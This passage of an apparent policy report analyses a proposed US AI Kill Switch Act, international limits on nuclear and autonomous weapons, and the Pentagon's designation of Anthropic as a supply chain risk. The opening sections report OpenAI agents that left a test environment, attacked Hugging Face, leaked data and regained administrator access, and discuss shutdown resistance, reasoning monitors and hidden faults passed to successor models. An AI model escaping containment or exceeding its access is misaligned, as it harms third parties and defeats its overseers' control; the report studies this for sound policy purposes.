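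The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's evaluation was a structured test, so the company could claim the exclusion. DHS could reply that the bill limits red-teaming to a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI had never offered the main model involved to customers. Congress could fix much of this by making the exclusion end as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

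In the other case, the government learned in June that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. DHS would probably have had no covered incident on which to base an order, because a user getting around a safeguard is different from a model pursuing an unintended goal.

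Even if the Act had covered the Hugging Face attack, an order would have come too late to stop it. The attack was over by 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its role a week later. If the deadline ran from that discovery, the report to DHS would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

### Acting on an event or on a capability

Under the Kill Switch Act, the government could issue an order only after an event, such as a model resisting shutdown. Officials could usually establish what happened from logs and witnesses, and Congress would not need to define recursive self-improvement (RSI). A rule based on capability, such as the precursor clause in the Sanders-Casar bill, can apply before anything goes wrong, but officials must decide what a model can do and whether that meets the legal definition.

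Waiting for an incident before acting is reasonable if the first one is likely to be small and people can learn from it, as in July, but it is a poor way to prevent irreversible harm.

An event-based rule may also miss RSI entirely. If an AI system designed and trained its successor because a company told it to, it would be pursuing the goal its developer intended. The Act would give DHS no reason to intervene, however fast the research went. If the system passed a hidden fault to its successor, that might count as a loss of control, but perhaps nobody would notice until much later.

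Lawmakers could make an event-based rule apply earlier by choosing a less serious event as the trigger, such as the unauthorised internet access in late May, which did little visible harm but came about six weeks before the attack. A capability threshold could also determine which models need close monitoring.

OpenAI's new internal rules combine the two. They require monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing in which the models can use tools. If the monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A law modelled on these rules would need a measure of general capability to decide which models to monitor, but it would not need to define RSI.

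### The case for the Act and the fear of misuse

The sponsors mainly argue that no law requires developers of powerful AI systems to keep a working way to stop them. OpenAI's response in July supports this argument. The company reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models by 23 July, but six days later it shut down another version that it had missed. A company that had to show in advance that it could shut down its models would have a strong reason to keep a complete list of the ones it was running.

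Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, argues that customers will trust companies that can stop their agents, saying "brakes are the reason cars go fast". The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a shutdown capability. The poll supports requiring companies to have this capability more clearly than it supports giving the government power to order a shutdown.

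Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that such a power over information technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abused it. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed, partly because of similar worries about free speech.

The bill's wording makes this fear reasonable. A customer service agent that offered refunds against its instructions might be pursuing an unintended goal, and an unfriendly administration could call that a loss of control. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

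The June export controls show that the government can already force a model offline. The Act would at least require a proportionate response and a report to Congress, but officials could still use export controls instead.

Thierer also warns of "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. Any minimum standard carries that risk, but developers currently have no federal shutdown standard to meet. Reason also cites critics who call the bill a hasty reaction to a single incident. Their objection is less convincing because the bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

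### When a model has already acted elsewhere

OpenAI could stop its models in July because they were running on its own computers, but it could not undo what they had already done elsewhere. The agents had copied some private data to public pages, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace access credentials. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service.

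If a model copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, switching off the original would not stop the copy. Nor can a developer switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Switching off a model can also do damage if essential services depend on it, so the bill requires DHS to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules.

A shutdown order could also come too late. At Hugging Face, the agents went from an initial foothold to extensive control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. To stop them in that time, DHS would have had to learn of the attack, consult two other senior officials and issue an order. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the Act immediately to solve such problems. In an attack that fast, the Act's requirement for a working off switch would help more than DHS's power to order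 its use, provided the company's staff were watching and had permission to use the switch.

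## International limits on nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons

Governments have accepted one narrow limit on military AI and are still debating a much broader one. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The broader limit would cover autonomous weapons in general, from naval guns that shoot down missiles to drones that hunt for tanks. States have discussed it in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years without deciding whether the result would be binding.

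### The agreement on nuclear launch

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear commitment at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments included it as a brief statement in their accounts of the talks, without definitions, inspections or penalties. The next month, Congress wrote a matching policy into the annual American defence law, stating that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards and that people must still take deliberate action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The law covers carrying out the order as well as giving it, but as a statement of policy it creates no offence.

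The two presidents gave up little, since hardly any leader would want a machine to make this decision. The main motive for automation is the fear that a surprise attack would kill a country's leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership stopped responding, a few officers in a deep bunker could order retaliation. Because even Perimeter left the decision to people, it would arguably comply with the 2024 statement, which does not specify who must have control.

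Governments disagree more about the systems that surround the launch decision. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

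Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. They seem more willing to make such a promise in their own words than to accept a demand from the UN.

### AI around the decision

A president can keep full control of a launch decision and still base it on a machine's mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data might raise fewer false alarms, but an officer who saw only its conclusion would have less evidence for judging whether it was wrong.

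Even a very accurate warning system would usually be wrong when it reported an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it checks once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so if that continued, every attack the system reported would be a false alarm.

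The 2024 statement also does not rule out AI that advises commanders. A leader with ten minutes to respond might still make the decision, but from three options on a screen, after software had discarded the others and predicted how the enemy would react to each. The 2022 promise comes closer to covering this because it mentions "informing" decisions, but it is unclear whether approving the software years earlier would count as controlling its advice.

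Autonomous conventional weapons could also make a nuclear launch more likely, even if AI plays no part in the launch decision. Some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and some radars and satellites serve both kinds of force. An autonomous drone hunting for missile launchers might destroy a nuclear one. The other side could mistake this for the start of an attempt to disarm it and might consider using its remaining nuclear missiles before it lost them.

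In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to open a separate discussion of military AI that could take up such systems, with the United States and Russia among those opposed. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that states held the first informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. These meetings are for sharing views, and any rules would need a further mandate.

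### What Trump and Xi added

At the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, planned a memorandum on military crisis communications and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They were further apart on limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reported that Xi wanted AI development to stay under human control, while Trump suggested he would keep opposing guardrails.

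If a drone destroyed a nuclear launcher by mistake, a direct channel between the two governments would let the attacker explain the error before the other side responded. This works only if the other side answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI" (superintelligence), the administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

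Taken literally, the first part would rule out any drone that picks its own target. But Bessent was on television, recounting a conversation, and he did not define "major action". The Chinese state news agency's account, which Rediff also quotes, contains only a general wish to keep AI under human control. Two days later, the talks in Geneva ended with the United States still opposed to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

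### Whether anyone could check the nuclear commitment

No foreign government could reliably verify that a nuclear power was keeping a promise to limit AI in launch decisions. American and Russian inspectors used to count each other's missiles under arms control treaties, and satellites can photograph silos, but neither method can detect whether software ranks a president's options. A government that let foreigners study its command system would also show them how to disable it.

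Members of Congress can do some checking by questioning American officers in closed hearings and reading contracts, and the 2024 law gives them a standard to apply. China has no comparable independent legislature.

The commitment therefore depends mainly on each leader's interest in keeping it. Leaders have a strong interest in making the final decision themselves, but a weaker one in keeping automation out of early warning and advice, where it could save several minutes.

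### Why autonomous weapons are harder

Armed forces have much more reason to want autonomous weapons than automatic nuclear launch. A drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Many countries already have weapons with some of these abilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems and Harpy-type munitions, all of which can attack under set conditions without a person firing each shot.

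A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a test that let drones select and kill targets without human oversight. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met the following year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023, members asked a group of government experts to draft the "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its text on 4 September 2026.

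### The definition

Small edits to the definition of an autonomous weapon have changed which weapons it covers. The GGE on LAWS's November 2024 version, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), covered weapons that could "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The December 2025 version, in the group's *Rolling text* (2025), requires that a weapon be able to "identify, select, and engage". If a person marks ten tanks on a map and a drone chooses which of them to hit, the drone selects and engages but does not identify, so it met the older definition but probably does not meet the newer one.

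A U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, instead uses the phrase "identify, select, or engage". Read literally, that could cover a homing missile that a pilot has already aimed at a particular aircraft.

The September 2026 text defines autonomous weapons by what they are "capable of" doing. The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a UN-transcribed meeting that what a weapon was designed to do does not matter. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape the definition by describing the autonomous mode as a backup.

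He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as tanks, and let it choose among those it finds, the definition still covers the weapon.

It is also hard to decide what counts as part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software commanding a force may soon choose the targets and assign drones to them, so a definition should cover that software as well as the munition. The drafts refer to weapons and "functionally integrated" components. A server that sends orders to a hundred simple drones might fit that description, but a government could argue that it was only a planning tool.

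### Bans, restrictions and late cuts

The experts' approach is to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft, which would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as international humanitarian law requires. That law obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions.

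For other autonomous weapons, the draft required human judgement and control, with specific measures to put them into practice. Armed forces would have to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions. The weapons would have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The group dropped those four requirements in the last week of talks. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The group also removed references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. A rule that covers only use might let a country build and stockpile weapons that it could not lawfully use.

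In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a meeting transcript, In den Bosch explained one of the deletions. Some governments rejected the word "shall" in a paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. He therefore removed the paragraph and left its subject, which according to Austria included manufacture, for later negotiations.

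The adopted text still requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The ICRC had wanted two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because software would struggle to recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects can stop being lawful targets. For example, a bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians by the time the weapon arrives.

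### The November Review Conference

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, the same deadline the Global Call set for AI red lines generally. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

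Any member of the CCW can block a decision or use procedural rules to delay one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to several meetings being cancelled that week. The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Its members told the experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding.

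Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument is "still open". This is an advance on the previous mandate, which called only for elements, but it doesn't oblige any of the treaty's opponents to change their position by 2028.

### Votes and positions

Support looks much stronger at the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Each autumn its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and then the full Assembly votes on it. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

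| Year | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

India and Russia opposed the resolution in the first committee vote, and China abstained (United Nations, 2023). In October 2026 the committee approved a new resolution with 163 votes in favour, and the ICRC described it as a call to negotiate an instrument.

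These votes overstate the support for a treaty. A government risks little by voting for a resolution, because the text does not bind it. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries that had said they were ready to start negotiations. Seventy of them belonged to the CCW, a small majority of its 128 members. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number had risen from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March, but it grew little after that.

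The United States and Russia say existing law is enough, according to Le Poidevin (2026). The American delegation wants more work on how that law applies. In March it proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", WILPF reports. At a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Greater accuracy might reduce harm, but Russia has not offered to publish results that could test the claim.

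China said at the same meeting that it supports new rules if everyone agrees to them. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's commitment to human control leaves ample room for interpretation. In a 2022 paper, China listed several traits of weapons it considers unacceptable, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under a ban on that basis.

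India now calls the agreed elements a strong foundation, but it wants more time for discussion and worries that a treaty would stigmatise useful technology. It also opposes parallel talks elsewhere.

Austria told the September meeting that another round of discussion would not settle anything. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the landmine treaty, but it still made the weapon less acceptable in much of the world. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could face the same pressure sooner, since its members might have to fight an opponent that used these weapons. South Africa also wants negotiations but prefers to keep them in the CCW so that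 everyone is included.

### One loitering munition under two tests

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Suppose an operator launches one into a ten-by-ten-kilometre area, with orders to destroy any tank it finds within two hours. The enemy jams the radio link, so she can no longer see through its camera or call it back. After an hour, its software identifies a tank and the munition attacks.

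The September definition covers this weapon because the operator chose only a category of target and the munition selected the individual tank. If she had sent it after a particular column reported by a scout, the column would be a "specific group of targets". The attack might then fall outside the definition, even if the munition selected which tank in the column to hit.

States have never agreed on what "meaningful human control" means, and whether the operator had it depends on the definition. On a strict reading, a person must approve each strike, so the munition should have stopped searching for targets when it lost the link. A looser reading requires the operator to understand the weapon and set suitable limits on its targets, area and flying time, as the experts suggested in 2023. On that reading, she may well have had control of the attack even though she never saw the tank. Under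 the American wording, it might be enough that she honestly and carefully judged the attack lawful when she launched the munition.

Under a test of predictable effects, whether an autonomous munition is acceptable depends mainly on what else is in the area it searches. Suppose its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank. In an empty desert, where it might fly over two civilian trucks, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.2%. If it flies over 2,000 civilian vehicles on a busy road, the chance is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The operator has the same amount of control in both cases, but could reasonably expect the munition to spare civilians only in the desert.

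The calculation assumes that the error rate from testing still applies on the day of the attack and that mistakes are independent. Snow, or a kind of farm machine absent from the tests, could make both assumptions false. The loss of the words on predictability and reliability therefore matters, because without a duty to test in varied conditions, an operator may have no good basis for predicting anything.

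The two tests can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the link works, but twenty munitions above the road send the operator blurred images and she has three seconds to approve or reject each strike. Every attack now has her approval, yet civilians may be hardly any safer.

| Attack on tanks | A person approves each strike | A person sets suitable limits | Effects are predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
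| Empty desert, no radio link | No | Probably | Probably |
| Busy road, no radio link | No | Doubtful | No |
| Busy road, three seconds per image | Yes, formally | Doubtful | Probably not |

An attacker also has to verify that the target is military. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that nobody can fully meet this duty when activating the weapon. The operator can check that there are tanks in the target area, but she cannot check the specific object that the munition will choose an hour later. Either a person has to check again before the strike or the software has to do part of the verification, and it is legally unclear whether software may do this.

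The test of predictable effects does more to protect civilians, because it covers where and how armed forces use the weapon. A requirement for human control makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A treaty could include both, as the July draft did.

### What armed forces could disclose

National policies are the easiest information for states to publish. The United States already publishes its policy, which does not prohibit autonomous weapons. At the September meeting, both India and the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. A useful policy would state who may authorise an attack, the largest area and longest flight they may allow, and whether the weapon may target people. Outsiders could then compare a particular attack with the country's own rules, even without a treaty.

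Legal reviews would be more informative but also more sensitive. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. Governments rarely publish these reviews, which may describe a weapon's weaknesses. Governments could instead publish a list of the weapons they reviewed, the questions they asked and the conditions they attached, such as a ban on use in towns.

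Software updates make it unclear when a weapon counts as new. An update that lets a munition recognise trucks as well as tanks may need a new review, while one that corrects its battery display does not. France and the United States named the review of modified systems as an unresolved issue. A reasonable rule would require a new review whenever an update changes the weapon's target categories or noticeably changes how it performs on the original tests.

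A 1971 agreement offers a good precedent for incident notices. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. The new American-Chinese channel could carry similar notices when an autonomous weapon left its assigned area or failed to respond to a recall order. This would work best between rivals that were not at war, because a country at war is unlikely to tell its enemy how its drones malfunction. It might, however, report a failure confidentially to the ICRC.

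Logs could help investigators establish what happened in an attack. Investigators would need the operator's orders, the software version, the limits on area and time, and what the sensors recorded before the strike. A loitering munition usually destroys its memory when it explodes, and jamming can prevent it from sending the data back. In the example above, investigators might have only the launch station's records, which would still show whether the operator had chosen a two-hour search beside a busy road.

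Armed forces could keep such logs secret and still show that they hadn't altered them later. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash. An army could deposit the hash with a neutral body after each attack and keep the log itself. Investigators would later recalculate the hash from the log and check that it matched the deposited one. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a system of this kind in 2013. Such a system can't prove that the log was accurate in the first place, or that the army recorded every attack.

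### The objection that nobody can inspect software

A drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that does not, and an army that had removed the approval step could restore it just before an inspection. Checking one drone would also reveal little about others.

Governments are unlikely to let inspectors read the software either. Before the experts adopted their report, Turkey put on record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that even after an attack, public information does not always establish how far people were involved.

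States have banned weapons without inspections before, with mixed results. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and such lasers have not become common weapons. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after joining it. States would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban on autonomous drones than on the laser ban, because these drones are valuable on a battlefield full of jamming, while blinding lasers were of limited use to armies.

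Rules about things that outsiders can see are more promising. Investigators may never learn whether a person approved a strike, but they can often find out what it hit. If states accepted the ICRC's two rules, strong evidence that an autonomous weapon had targeted people or a civilian bus would point to a violation. Wreckage could help show that the weapon was autonomous, for example if it included a targeting computer but no way to receive commands. The attacker could respond with a log that matched its hash, and refusing to produce one would count against it. The evidence would sometimes be ambiguous, because a person could also have aimed the weapon at the bus.

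Governments can inspect their own weapons even if they refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the United States to certify autonomous systems before it awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system works and how it is most likely to fail. A legislature can refuse to fund a weapon that fails, and it can ask for the code. These domestic checks would catch some dangerous weapons before anyone used them and can start without an agreement in Geneva, though they would not reassure a rival.

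## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

An AI company can also limit what a military does with AI by refusing to sell its models for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company would let the military use Claude for almost anything except lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restriction beyond what the law requires, and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. A California court struck down one version of the designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

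### The terms at issue

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at first. With the limits in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

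That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The clause allows autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements and purchases, and an AI system might combine them for a whole population, which human analysts could never do.

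The two sides also clashed over a military operation abroad. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. An Anthropic executive commented to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers on Claude's role in the operation, and Pentagon officials took the comment as a challenge to their use of the model. Dario Amodei later told them that Anthropic had no objection.

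### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would mean treating Claude as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

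Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and told all companies that do business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two different laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier Michael had written a memo calling Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

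### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for appeals. The results differ partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
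| Broadest wording for what they might do | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, but found the wider measures "illegal and baseless". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

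The appeals court majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused first on the word "manipulate". They reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that a supplier's motive for doing so is legally irrelevant. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions.

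In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit then considered whether the Pentagon had enough evidence of a risk. The court cited times Claude had refused government users' requests, as well as the dispute over the overseas operation. It held that together these gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

The law also allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic said that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labelling the company a threat. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have stigmatised Anthropic just as much. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

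Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant hostile or deceptive interference. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes could face the same label. National Law Review gives the example of an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Because the company could "deny" the government access, it might count as a risk too.

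The different wording of the two laws can explain why only one designation survived, but not why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. In the passages quoted by Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority relied on the timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating until he rejected its terms. Lin relied on what officials wrote, such as Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The timing is good evidence that the contract dispute set off the designation, but the memo strongly suggests that Anthropic's public statements also played a part.

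### Whether Anthropic could make Claude fail in an operation

Katsas described the danger of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Michael had gone further in his memo and suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

The evidence in California did not support that suggestion. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The model does not change on its own. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after delivery. The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply changed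 ones later.

The more realistic worry, and one a commander could reasonably raise, is a refusal that Anthropic trained into the model and nobody noticed in testing. If a model wrongly refuses one lawful request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 requests would miss the problem about 90% of the time, but an operation with 5,000 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

But this worry applies to every supplier. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The best-documented refusals in the record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

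### Why a military might refuse a supplier's veto

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that elected leaders answer to voters for how a country fights, while a company's executives do not. The institute also made this argument in court in support of the government. The paper adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is dangerous even if the supplier means no harm.

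A veto is also impractical in a fast operation, because no commander would want to wait for a company's approval while missiles were approaching. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. Even so, officers would have to know in advance what the limits covered, and governments still disagree, after years of trying, on which weapons count as autonomous.

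The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If five companies each had their own list of forbidden uses, a system that combined their models could lawfully do only what all five allowed, and its operators would have to track every change to the lists.

Michael has described Anthropic's terms as more restrictive than the court record does. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the company forbade weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, which is sympathetic to the government, reports that Anthropic allowed weapons development. The case against giving Anthropic a veto does not depend on the exaggeration, because even two limits would leave a private company deciding what they meant.

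### Why a supplier might insist

Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. The company knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and it concluded from its own training and tests that the model was not ready to choose whom to kill. The appeals court also took seriously the possibility of AI models "hallucinating inappropriate targets". A manufacturer can refuse to certify its product for a particular use without claiming authority over the military.

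The surveillance limit is harder to defend as a technical warning because Anthropic objected mainly to the surveillance itself, though it also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A company may decline such work on principle, but a different company could use the same freedom to impose a much worse principle on the armed forces.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic would help it move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. This offer counts in Anthropic's favour, because the Pentagon could have kept full control of its operations by switching.

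Seventeen former national security officials supported a rehearing in a brief, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that companies will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They also thought the government would lose access to useful technology, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws.

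The Pentagon has the better argument about who should have the final say over a military operation. That argument justifies buying from another supplier, and perhaps writing a contract that forbids hidden refusals. It does much less to justify barring other companies from using Claude in their defence work, particularly when Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

### The position in December 2026

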